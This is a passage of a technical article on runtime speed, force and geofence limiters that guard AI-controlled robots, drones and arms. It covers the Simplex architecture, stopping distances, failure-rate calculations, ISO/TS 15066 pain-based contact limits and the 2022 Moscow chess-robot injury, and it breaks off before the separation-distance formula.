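# Speed, force and geofence limits on AI-controlled machines

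## What a limit outside the model is, and why it is used

A runtime limit is a bound on a machine's speed, force or location that a component checks while the machine operates. Machine builders used such limits long before artificial intelligence. Robots, drones, aircraft and cars now take more and more of their movement commands from a learned controller, which is software that developers train on data. Nobody can verify this software's behaviour for every input, so builders now also use runtime limits to constrain it. A separate component, the limiter, sits between the learned controller and the motors. It compares each command, or the resulting motion, with the limit and intervenes when the machine would otherwise exceed it.

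Speed limits are the simplest kind. Force limiting keeps contact force and pressure on a person below set values. A geofence is a geographic boundary, stored as coordinates or map data, that the machine must not cross. A limiter that intervenes also needs to bring the machine to what engineers call a safe state, which is standstill for a warehouse cart and hovering or landing for a drone.

An ISO/IEC (2024) technical report on AI and functional safety (the branch of engineering that deals with control systems that fail) recognises this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions guard AI-controlled equipment, as one of three ways to use AI with safety functions. The other two are putting AI inside the safety function and using AI to design it.

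### A rover with two speed limits

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled rover that drives itself along a laboratory corridor in Pisa. Its top speed is about 3 m/s. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and on either side, and a neural network turns those three distances into a forward speed and a turning rate. The researchers trained the network in simulation by trial and error, rewarding it for progress, adding 300 points for reaching the end of the corridor and subtracting 100 for hitting something.

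Any caution the network shows near walls comes from that penalty. This is a learned limit, a tendency from training that may not carry over to situations unlike the training. The designers also gave the network's last layer a function that keeps every output within a fixed range, so the network cannot command a speed above 1 m/s. That cap is built in rather than learned, but it is still in the same program as the network.

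The outside limit runs in a separate partition of the same computer, and only that partition can drive the motors. It divides the space around the rover into three zones. It caps the commanded speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a human operator acknowledges the stop. Beyond the zones, it passes the network's command through unchanged.

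To test the arrangement, the researchers acted as an intruder and doubled the network's output, which raised the built-in cap from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The network also steered worse, and the rover weaved from side to side on the straight, probably, the researchers think, because it had never driven so fast before. The weaving took it close to the walls and so into the zones, where the separate component cut its speed, and it finished the course without a collision or a safety stop. This is thin evidence, because the attack was a single number sent through a channel the researchers had built for the purpose, and they concede that it might not count as a proper cyber-attack. But the test does show a difference in kind between the two limits, since doubling the output undid the cap inside the network's program and did not change the zone limits.

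### Clipping, stopping and handing over

Clipping replaces any value above the limit with the limit itself, so under a limit of 1.5 m/s, a command of 2 m/s becomes 1.5 m/s. It is useful because the machine can keep working. Clipping suits quantities such as speed, where less is usually safer. It is less suitable for steering, because half of a swerve around an obstacle can be worse than the whole swerve or none. A more refined method for such cases is a safety filter, which changes a command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine within its limits.

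Even after a limiter clips a speed command, the machine may not move at the commanded speed. The rover's wheels slipped on the smooth corridor floor, and Nesti and colleagues had to find their zone speeds by experiment. A limiter that measures actual wheel speed catches excess speed caused by a faulty motor drive as well as by a faulty network. The final draft of ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks (2023) has a separate clause on overspeed detection, and the published text lists autonomous mobile robots among the machines it covers.

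Stopping is the blunter method. When the researchers in Pisa threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the limiter ordered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. How much a stop improves safety depends on the safe state it leads to. A cart stopped on a level floor needs no further control, but a hovering drone still needs its motors, its battery and an estimate of its position. Stopping can cause problems even for a cart. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Robotics that has not yet been through field trials, lists a robot that cannot move as a hazard, alongside one that sits in a restricted zone. It also treats restarting too early, with a person still 0.8 m away, as an unsafe action.

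The remaining method is to hand the machine to a different controller, and the standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It was meant for upgrading factory and defence software without a shutdown, and did not involve machine learning. They were concerned that plants kept outdated code because any change was risky. The usual protection is to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this fails for upgrades. The vote ignores a new version if only a minority of the copies have it, and lets its bugs through if a majority do. Simplex keeps a trusted controller running beside the new one and judges the new one by how the plant behaves. In a demonstration,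 a computer balanced an upright pole while the audience was invited to insert any bugs they liked into the control software. The researchers reported that no bug could make the balancing worse than the trusted controller's.

The architecture has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. In the machines considered here this is the learned controller.
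- A safe controller is simple enough to trust and often does little more than halt the machine. This is the fallback controller.
- A safety monitor watches the state of the machine and decides which of the two is in charge. It does the limiter's work.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a fast sorting routine is too complicated to verify, but a slow one can be verified. A checker can confirm in a single pass that a list is in order, so the system can run the fast routine, check its answer, and fall back on the slow one if the answer is wrong or late. The final result is always correct, even if the fast routine has errors, provided that routine can only rearrange the items. Physical control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a given command was the right one. A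 monitor can instead check whether the fallback controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects the command if recovery might not be possible and otherwise allows it, even though it may not be the right command.

That rule means the learned controller should keep the machine in states from which the fallback controller can recover, a condition that is easy to overlook. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which runs only conventional software. Its normal flight controller is elaborate, while the secondary one is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. To benefit from having both, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. Nesti and colleagues applied the same idea to their own balancing pole. They calculated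 a region of angles and speeds from which the fallback controller is mathematically certain to recover, used its edge as the boundary, and returned control to the network only in a smaller region near upright.

### Why the limiter has to act early

A moving machine does not stop at the moment of the command. The distance it still covers is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

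where reaction time runs from the event until the brakes take hold, and braking is the deceleration they then achieve. A robot at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 2 m/s² travels 0.4 m before it begins to slow and another 1.0 m while slowing, 1.4 m in all. At 1 m/s the total is 0.45 m. A limiter that waits until the faster robot reaches a line will therefore bring it to rest 1.4 m beyond the line.

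Solving the same equation for speed gives the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in a given distance:

speed = √((braking × reaction time)² + 2 × braking × distance) − braking × reaction time

One metre from the boundary, the robot in the example may travel at no more than 1.64 m/s. A limit on position therefore also limits speed, and the permitted speed falls as the robot nears the boundary. Limits that only slow the machine must also act early. Negri proposes that a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 m/s should do no more than 1 m/s within 2 m of a person. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, slowing from 2 to 1 m/s takes 1.15 m, so the limiter has to start responding when the person is 3.15 m away, assuming the person stands still.

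de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, build the same reasoning into a proof. Their machine is a small drone that must stay inside a rectangle. They call a state of the drone enforceable if some command exists that leads, one control period later, to another enforceable state. A command is safe only if every state it could lead to is enforceable. When the learned controller issues a safe command the limiter passes it on; otherwise the limiter substitutes a safe one, and by definition there always is one. A drone that starts in an enforceable state can then never leave the set. In practice the limiter overrides the drone's direction as soon as its distance to a side of the rectangle is no more than the sum of two lengths, the distance it can fly in one control period and the distance its inertia can carry it after the correction.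 These correspond to the two terms of the stopping-distance formula.

These limits depend on a maximum reaction time, and software is often late. Negri describes a scenario in which a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the control system's delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds with no individual part at fault. At 2 m/s, that adds about 0.3 m to the stopping distance. To handle late commands, de Niza and colleagues add a second guard, a timer that sends a hover command if the drone has received no command just before the deadline. In their laboratory test, a person with a game controller stood in for the learned controller, and the component that overran was the limiter. It checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and they could not guarantee how long the solver would take. The timer still kept the drone inside its rectangle.

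### The argument in four premises

The case for putting the limit outside the model comes down to this:

1. Nobody can verify the learned controller for all the inputs it may meet.
2. Engineers can verify the limiter, because it is small and they specify it completely in advance.
3. Bounds on speed, force and place also bound the harm.
4. The limiter does not fail together with the learned controller.

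If all four hold, the people who certify the machine no longer need to know much about the model. Its developers can retrain or replace it without invalidating the proof about the limiter.

Few engineers would dispute that large models cannot be verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) names two obstacles to proving properties of the large general-purpose models that now go into robots. The models are too big, and somebody would first have to define correct behaviour for a component whose tasks are open-ended. The paper recommends moving the effort to the system around the model, with a Simplex layer at run time. Direct proofs of some properties may well be feasible for a network as small as the one in the Pisa rover, which has three inputs and two hidden layers of a hundred neurons.

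The claim about the limiter holds for its logic, but less clearly for the system that runs it. A proof like the one for the drone covers a mathematical model, which includes an assumed figure for how far inertia carries the drone, and a gust of wind could carry it farther. Sha adds conditions on the computer. Faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the trusted part, and the trusted part must run on time and keep working through every fault the designers have assumed. The rover met these conditions only in part. Its limiter was simple, but it ran on a stripped-down version of Ubuntu Linux with ready-made drivers from the scanner's manufacturer, which together contained a good deal of unverified code.

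Limits on speed, force and place can contain harm only if they restrict what causes it. They help with collisions because halving a moving body's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. In a similar medical example from Sha, a pump that lets a patient request more painkiller has to be safe whatever the patient presses, and a cap on the dose can achieve that because the danger is an overdose. But limits on speed, force and place would not stop a robot from carrying the wrong medicine to a bedside at walking pace.

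Of the premises behind an outside limit, independence is the easiest to lose without anyone noticing. In the rover, the limiter's partition reads the laser scanner, reduces the scan to three distances and passes the same three distances to the network, so an object that the scanner misses is missing for both. Less obviously, the limiter's side zones depended on a speed cap inside the program it was there to guard. The researchers kept these zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many stops with no danger present (nuisance interventions). They justified this partly by noting that the network cannot ask for more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that cap. Nothing went wrong in the run they report, but their validation at the full 3 m/s covered only obstacles straight ahead.

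How independent a limiter can be depends largely on what it has to sense. A plain speed cap needs only the wheel speed. A cap that tightens near people also needs their location, which in Negri's proposal comes from the robot's AI perception. The target is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. That appears to allow up to 1,000 misses, and a limit that depends on detection would not tighten in any of them.

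### Failure rates and performance levels

Even verified logic runs on hardware that can break. Safety engineers call a failure dangerous if it leaves the hazard uncontrolled, as when a limiter silently lets everything through. A limiter that halts the robot for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously, because the hazard is still under control. The dangerous failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour.

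Two families of standards sort limiters by this rate. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which most machine builders use, has performance levels from a to e. The ranges below come from *Performance Level (PL)*, a page in a Schneider Electric product manual. The matching integrity levels come from IFA (2017), published by the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance.

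| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Designers determine the level a machine needs by asking whether the likely injury would heal, how often and for how long people are in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. Slow movement is easier to avoid, so a lower speed limit can reduce the reliability that the standard requires.

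Now suppose that a learned controller commands an overspeed 0.1 times an hour, and that the limiter fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times an hour. A failed limiter stays failed, so the next overspeed command, about ten hours later on average, gets through. If this reveals the fault and a technician repairs the limiter, each failure leads to one overspeed. The machine therefore overspeeds about 10⁻⁶ times an hour, not the 10⁻⁷ that multiplying the two rates would give.

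Repair matters more than it appears to in the example. If nobody notices the overspeeds and the limiter is checked only every 1,000 hours, a failure goes undetected for 500 hours on average and lets 50 overspeeds through, which raises the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵. An automatic self-test every hour would catch most failures before the next bad command and lower the rate to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A limiter's performance level therefore depends on the quality of its self-tests, as well as the lifetime of its parts and whether it has a second channel to take over from the first. ISO (2026) has issued a technical report on doing such calculations with Markov models, which track a system as it moves between working, failed and repaired states.

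All of this assumes that the limiter's failures are unrelated to the controller's. Suppose one overspeed command in 1,000 is caused by something that also keeps the limiter from detecting it, such as glare on a shared sensor or a corrupted map. Those commands occur at a rate of 0.1 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴ per hour, and all of them get through. The total rate of overspeed commands getting through is then a hundred times what it was, which is too high for even the lowest performance level. Making the limiter's hardware a hundred times more reliable would reduce that total by only about one per cent.

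To address common causes, ISO 13849 requires designers of limiters with self-tests or a second channel to score at least 65 of 100 points on a list of eight countermeasures, according to IFA. These guard against causes such as contamination, overheating or a short circuit. But the score concerns faults that disable both channels of the safety function at once, while the cause in the example is shared by the safety function and the model it guards. The hourly rate also covers only random hardware failures. Design faults, including software faults, fall under separate requirements, so a limiter can meet level e and still consistently enforce the wrong limit.

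The shared-cause contribution falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour only if at most one overspeed command in 100,000 has such a cause. As a rule of thumb, to show this by observation with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to see about 300,000 overspeed commands without a shared failure. At 0.1 overspeed commands an hour, that would take three million hours of driving, or four months for a thousand robots working around the clock, and the model could not be retrained during that time.

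## Force limits on robot arms that touch people

Most industrial robot arms work behind fences. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also built light arms with rounded edges, called collaborative robots or cobots, to work beside people without a fence. Collisions are always possible there, so the limiter keeps the arm slow and weak enough that a collision should hurt slightly at worst. In its simplest form, this method needs no information about where people are, because the same limits apply at all times. A camera fault that misleads the learned controller therefore doesn't affect them.

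In 2016 ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, the first document with standard safety requirements for people and robots working together. One of its four operating modes, power and force limiting, allows a moving arm to strike a person and sets separate limits for each part of the body.

### The 2025 revision

ISO/TS 15066 supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the arm as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. New editions of both parts came out in February 2025, the first since 2011. In the foreword to Part 2, ISO (2025) lists the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 among the main additions.

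The contact limits are now in Annex M of Part 2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review from the University of Twente, reports that the annex keeps the 2016 figures unchanged. The annex is informative, which in ISO's usage means it is guidance, but the main text has its own clauses on limiting force and checking the limits.

ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot". Under the new text, engineers validate the application rather than the arm as safe for shared work, because the same arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe collaborative robots are safe by design may skip the other precautions.

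ISO has not yet withdrawn the old edition, but Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expected it to do so in spring 2027. She also expected ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard in its own right. She leads the responsible working group and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. The European Union recognised both new parts under its machinery law on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

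Part 1 now sorts arms into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a paper from the Italian workers' compensation institute INAIL, give the conditions for Class I:

- The moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg.
- The centre point of the tool cannot exceed 250 mm/s.
- The arm cannot press with more than 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

To be in Class I, an arm must meet all three conditions without a safety function restricting it. Every other arm is in Class II. Manufacturers may build the safety functions of a Class I arm to performance level b, whereas Class II normally requires level d.

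Class I is attractive for an arm under a learned controller because no command can push the motors past their physical limits, so the bound does not depend on a limiter that might fail. But few factory jobs suit an arm this slow and weak, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

### Pain as the measure

The limits are based on experiments that measured how much pressure causes pain. Pain starts at lower forces than injury does, so an arm that stays within the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

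The main study took place at the University of Mainz and ended in October 2014. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, funded it and summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 29 points on the body in 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. Of these people, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A jig held each subject still while an automatic instrument pressed a small probe against the skin with steadily rising force to find the lowest force that caused pain. A film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. Ferraro and colleagues describe the probe as having a flat metal face of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges.

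| Body point | Median force at pain onset | 10th to 90th percentile | Median peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 N | 9 to 26 N | 66 N/cm² |
| Pad of the index finger | 58 N | 35 to 102 N | 185 N/cm² |

Pain thresholds differed by a factor of about three between the 10th and 90th percentiles at each of these points. The 12,047 measurements left 16 small bruises. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned that the thresholds do not readily apply to sick people.

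ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N on a clamped hand, more than twice the median at the finger pad. This is partly because the probe was small, and the same force hurts less when spread over a whole palm. The specification therefore also limits pressure, which matters when the contact is small or sharp-edged. The data are also weaker than the Mainz study alone would suggest. Zanella and colleagues trace the thresholds partly to older recommendations by German accident insurers. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, from the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, calls most of the limits preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey.

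The 50 N threshold for Class I raises a similar problem. Ferraro and colleagues justify it by stating that 50 N is below the pain-onset limits for every part of the body in the Mainz study. That may be true of the limits that standards committees drew from the data, but in the measurements themselves, half the subjects felt pain at the chewing muscle at 15 N or less.

### Clamping and brief impact

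A robot arm can hurt a person by trapping a hand against a table and continuing to press, which the specification calls quasi-static contact, or by knocking the hand aside, which it calls transient contact. The Mainz subjects experienced only slow pressing. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force, except on the skull, forehead and face, because tissue tolerates a short load better. This raises the hand limit from 140 to 280 N.

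Later experiments tested impacts directly. For DGUV, Fraunhofer researchers swung a pendulum against volunteers, raising the energy until they felt slight pain. Combined with the earlier data, the results gave limit values for 21 body parts. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured pain thresholds at 15 sites on 90 Korean men, using a collision machine they had built. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) tested 37 subjects, compared the results with existing studies and found that they varied considerably because each group had used different contact conditions. Doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody has yet merged these results into a settled set of impact limits.

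### From a force limit to a speed limit

A limiter must act early to enforce a force limit, as it must for a position limit, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit that applies before contact. The standard conversion models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass M and speed v, the body part has mass m and is at rest, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue.

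The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed, which follows from the conservation of momentum:

common speed = M × v / (M + m)

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had on its own. The difference is

energy in the spring = ½ × μ × v², where μ = M × m / (M + m)

μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives

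v = F / √(μ × k)

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any bounce happens after the force peaks.

In this example, the robot's effective mass, the part of its mass that takes part in the collision, is 12 kg. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) lists the specification's values for a hand as a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The usual values for the chest are 280 N, 25 N/mm and 40 kg. The formula uses stiffness in newtons per metre, so 25 N/mm becomes 25,000 N/m.

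| Contact | Permitted force | Stiffness | Reduced mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 9.23 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

The robot may hit a free hand at more than twice the speed at which it may hit a chest, even though the hand is stiffer, because the hand is light and is pushed away. A trapped hand can't move, so it acts like a body of unlimited mass. The reduced mass then becomes the full 12 kg of the robot and the lower clamping limit applies, which together cut the permitted speed by a factor of nine.

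The robot's weight also matters mainly when a person cannot move away. Doubling it to 24 kg lowers the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.15 to 0.10 m/s, but lowers the limit for a free hand only from 1.35 to 1.34 m/s.

The specification estimates an arm's effective mass by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Kirschner and colleagues put it at 2.9 kg for a Franka Emika arm in their test posture, where the rule gives 5.5 kg. The rule usually errs on the safe side by overestimating the mass, but Zanella and colleagues warn that in some postures it underestimates the mass and so permits too high a speed.

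### How an arm detects contact

The speed limit controls how hard the arm first hits a person. The arm also has to detect the contact and stop or back away so that it doesn't clamp the person.

The cheapest way for a robot arm to detect contact is to measure the current in its motors. The controller calculates how much current the planned motion should need and attributes any excess to an outside force. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), early force-limiting systems worked this way and stopped the robot once the estimate showed a contact. Friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate. More expensive arms have torque sensors in the joints, behind the gears, which measure the load more directly. A third option is to cover the arm with a soft skin. Passive skins only cushion the blow, but active skins also have sensors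 that detect the touch.

Current and torque methods both depend on an accurate setting for the load the arm is carrying. If the load is heavier than the setting, the extra weight registers as somebody pushing down, and correcting for it may hide a real push. The load is known in advance on an assembly line, but when a learned controller picks up whatever it finds, somebody or something has to update the setting each time.

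Detection is also slow compared with the collision. In the two-mass model the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation:

time to peak = (π / 2) × √(μ / k)

For the 12 kg robot, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact with a free hand, 20 with a trapped hand and 30 with a chest. An arm that needs 10 milliseconds to detect contact and begin braking therefore cannot affect the peak force on a free hand. On a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force reaches 140 N after less than 2 mm of compression.

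Some researchers limit energy instead of speed. In an energy tank, the limiter gives the controller an energy budget, subtracts whatever energy the controller puts into the arm, and weakens its commands as the budget runs out. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) sizes the tank from the contact limits. For the trapped hand above, the budget would be 0.13 joules, about the energy of a 100-gram apple after a 13 cm fall. The method suits a learned controller because the limiter only has to count energy and needs no information about the task. Zanella and colleagues warn that designers who want the arm to finish its work tend to fill the tank generously, and the tank has no limiting effect if it never runs low. They also warn that even a modest budget can do harm if the controller uses it all at once, so the limiter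 should restrict power too.

### Measured forces on commercial arms

To check an application, engineers drive the arm into a measuring device with a spring as stiff as the relevant body part. The device records the force over time and compares the first peak with the impact limit and the later, sustained force with the clamping limit. A pressure film can show whether the force is concentrated at one point.

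Kirschner and colleagues did this with four commercial arms. They used the formula to calculate a speed for each arm, treating the hand as trapped but allowing the higher limit of 280 N because these arms retreat quickly after a collision. They then ran each arm into the device near the centre of its workspace and again farther out.

| Arm | Speed | Force near the centre | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
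| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Five of the eight readings were above 280 N, and the highest exceeded it by more than half. The speeds in the table are also 8 to 10 per cent lower than the formula gives for these masses, so the arms should have had some margin. The Franka arm did worse when the more accurate effective mass was used. The formula then allowed 0.55 m/s, and the arm produced 413 N near the centre. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as one of the researchers holds shares in Franka Emika, but the results are unfavourable to the company's arm.

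The likely reason is that the formula describes a free mass that coasts into a spring. A real arm has motors that keep pushing until the controller responds, and the response time depends on the sensors, the brakes and the arm's posture. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the formula to predict the force on a trapped hand. They recommend force maps instead, which show the measured force for each speed and position of a given arm.

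They also tested a spring that represented the back, where the limit is 420 N. All but two of the 18 readings stayed below it, and the researchers took this as a sign that the formula is too cautious there. This half of their result is less convincing because most of the speeds they list for the back are far below what the formula gives with their own inputs, so we would expect low forces.

The specification defines an impact in one place by whether the person can recoil and in another by how long the contact lasts. A hand pinned to a table for a tenth of a second, until the arm retreats, meets the second definition but not the first. An engineer who looks only at the duration could class this as an impact on a free hand and allow about 1.3 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test a trapped hand at the speed permitted for a free one, because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their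 device could take. For the 12 kg robot, the formula predicts about 1,280 N in that case. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification has no explicit formula for the trapped case and recommend the one used above for the trapped hand.

The mass of the measuring device affects the result. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates free impacts with a body-part mass of 5.3 kg because the device weighs that much, while a real hand counts as 0.6 kg. This lowers the speed limit for the 12 kg robot from 1.35 m/s to 0.53 m/s. The device therefore gives a stricter test than a free hand would, but a more lenient one than a trapped hand would.

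Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours of testing to find a compliant speed for one position and one body part. Testing three positions and two body parts takes 5.2 hours, and the factory has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the robot cell. They consider this uneconomical for flexible workplaces. This retesting is an even bigger obstacle for a learned controller whose main attraction is that it can take on a new task without reprogramming.

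### Sharp tools

ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact, and its guidance is to avoid sharp contact in all cases. In the Mainz data, the median subject felt pain at the finger pad at a pressure of 185 N/cm². If that threshold holds for an area as small as one square millimetre, a point of that size would cause pain at a force of less than 2 N. No arm that does useful work can keep its contact force that low, and motor-current sensing is unlikely to detect such a light touch.

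The safe speed for an arm depends partly on the contact area of what it holds, which weakens the case for certifying a limit without regard to the model behind it. With a fixed tool, an engineer can measure the contact area once and set the speed accordingly. But a general-purpose learned controller determines whether the arm holds a sponge or a screwdriver, so the safe speed depends on a component that nobody can verify. A force limit in the arm cannot remove this dependence, but the integrator can by controlling what is within reach, for example by keeping sharp objects out of the workspace or fitting a gripper that shields them.

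### Heads

The face is the most sensitive region in the specification. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka arm without tool or load, which has an effective mass of 5.5 kg under the half-the-weight rule. The arm may move at up to 0.15 m/s if it could hit a face that is free to move, and at up to 0.10 m/s if the head could be trapped.

Both speeds are below the 250 mm/s that a Class I arm may reach, and a Class I arm can be almost as heavy as this one. The 50 N condition applies to how hard the arm can clamp, not to the peak force of an impact. An integrator who relies on the class alone would therefore miss that a heavy Class I arm at full speed could hit a face harder than the limits allow.

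### Children and the Moscow chess robot

None of the contact limits apply to children. The Mainz subjects were all adults, and several later studies used only men. One of them, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, tested 11 subjects, all men, because its funder asked the researchers to exclude gender differences. According to ISO (2025), the scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes service robots, consumer products and any place open to the public or to non-working adults. If an engineer applied the formula to a child but kept the adult force limit, it would perversely allow a higher speed than for an adult, because a child's hand is lighter.

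In July 2022 a chess-playing robot broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy at the Moscow Open. It had just removed one of his pieces when he quickly moved another onto the same square. The Washington Times (2022) reported from a video that the robot reached for the new piece and closed its gripper on his finger. It took about 15 seconds to free him. According to AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022), the organisers had rented the machine, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident. The boy finished the tournament in a cast.

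The accident could have happened with or without a learned controller. The contact lasted fifteen seconds, thirty times the longest contact that counts as an impact, so it was clamping, and the lower limits for clamping would have applied even to an adult. The robot evidently did not let go when it met resistance, and even an arm with good contact sensing might not have. When a gripper squeezes a finger, its two jaws push against each other, and hardly any of that force reaches the sensors in the arm's joints. A gripper therefore needs its own force limit. Grippers fall under Part 2 of ISO 10218, not Part 1, so whoever assembles the application is responsible for them.

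*Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) reports that the president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. He also said that players have to give the robot time after making a move. That rule doesn't limit the robot, and a seven-year-old in a chess match is likely to break it. The lack of injuries at earlier events offers little reassurance, because it doesn't show that the gripper was safe unless someone had put a finger in it.

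### The cost in speed

Engineers who build these systems object that the limits make the robot too slow to be worth having. A controller that does not know which body part it might hit has to assume the face. Zanella and colleagues compared this with a controller that knows the arm's posture and the body part and can rule out clamping. For contact with the chest, the well-informed controller may move the Franka arm at 1.55 m/s on average. The uninformed one may move it at 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. A movement of 1.5 m then takes 10 to 15 seconds instead of one. (The absolute speeds deserve some caution, as the review's figure for the hand implies a permitted force of about 400 N and not 280 N, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

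The limits could arguably be higher, because pain is not injury. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 body parts of 40 men and found that average pain onset ranged from 24 to 107 N, depending on the body part. The average maximum force the men could bear was about four times as high, ranging from 90 to 430 N. But much of that margin is already needed to allow for variation in robots and people, because a robot can exceed its intended force by half, according to measurements on commercial arms, and people differ by a factor of three in the Mainz data.

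The more common response is to let the arm move fast while people are far away and switch to contact limits as they approach, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes. This recovers most of the lost speed but gives up the main advantage of force limiting, which is that it works without detecting people. Zanella and colleagues observe that most industrial sites do not use perception to adapt their contact limits, partly because the technology is not mature or reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer simpler, cheaper systems.

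Changes to the hardware avoid this trade-off. Where the pressure limit is what restricts speed, doubling the contact area with a broader, padded surface doubles the permitted speed. An arm may also move faster if it is lighter or works in postures with a low effective mass. The layout of the workplace probably matters most. For the 12 kg robot in the example, removing every surface against which the arm could trap a hand raises the speed limit for contact with the hand from 0.15 to 1.35 m/s, whatever the learned controller commands.

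## Speed limits tied to distance in factories and warehouses

Separation monitoring ties a machine's speed limit to its distance from people. The machine may move fast while people are far away, but must slow as they approach and stop before anyone can touch it. A force limit, by contrast, keeps an arm slow even when nobody is near it. Separation monitoring also works for heavy arms and vehicles, which no practical force limit could make harmless. However, it depends on a sensor to detect people.

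Speed and separation monitoring was one of the four operating modes in ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, puts the rules for the separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet them. The contact-force values are only guidance.

### The protective distance

The central quantity is the protective distance, the smallest gap between person and robot at which the robot can still stop in time. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

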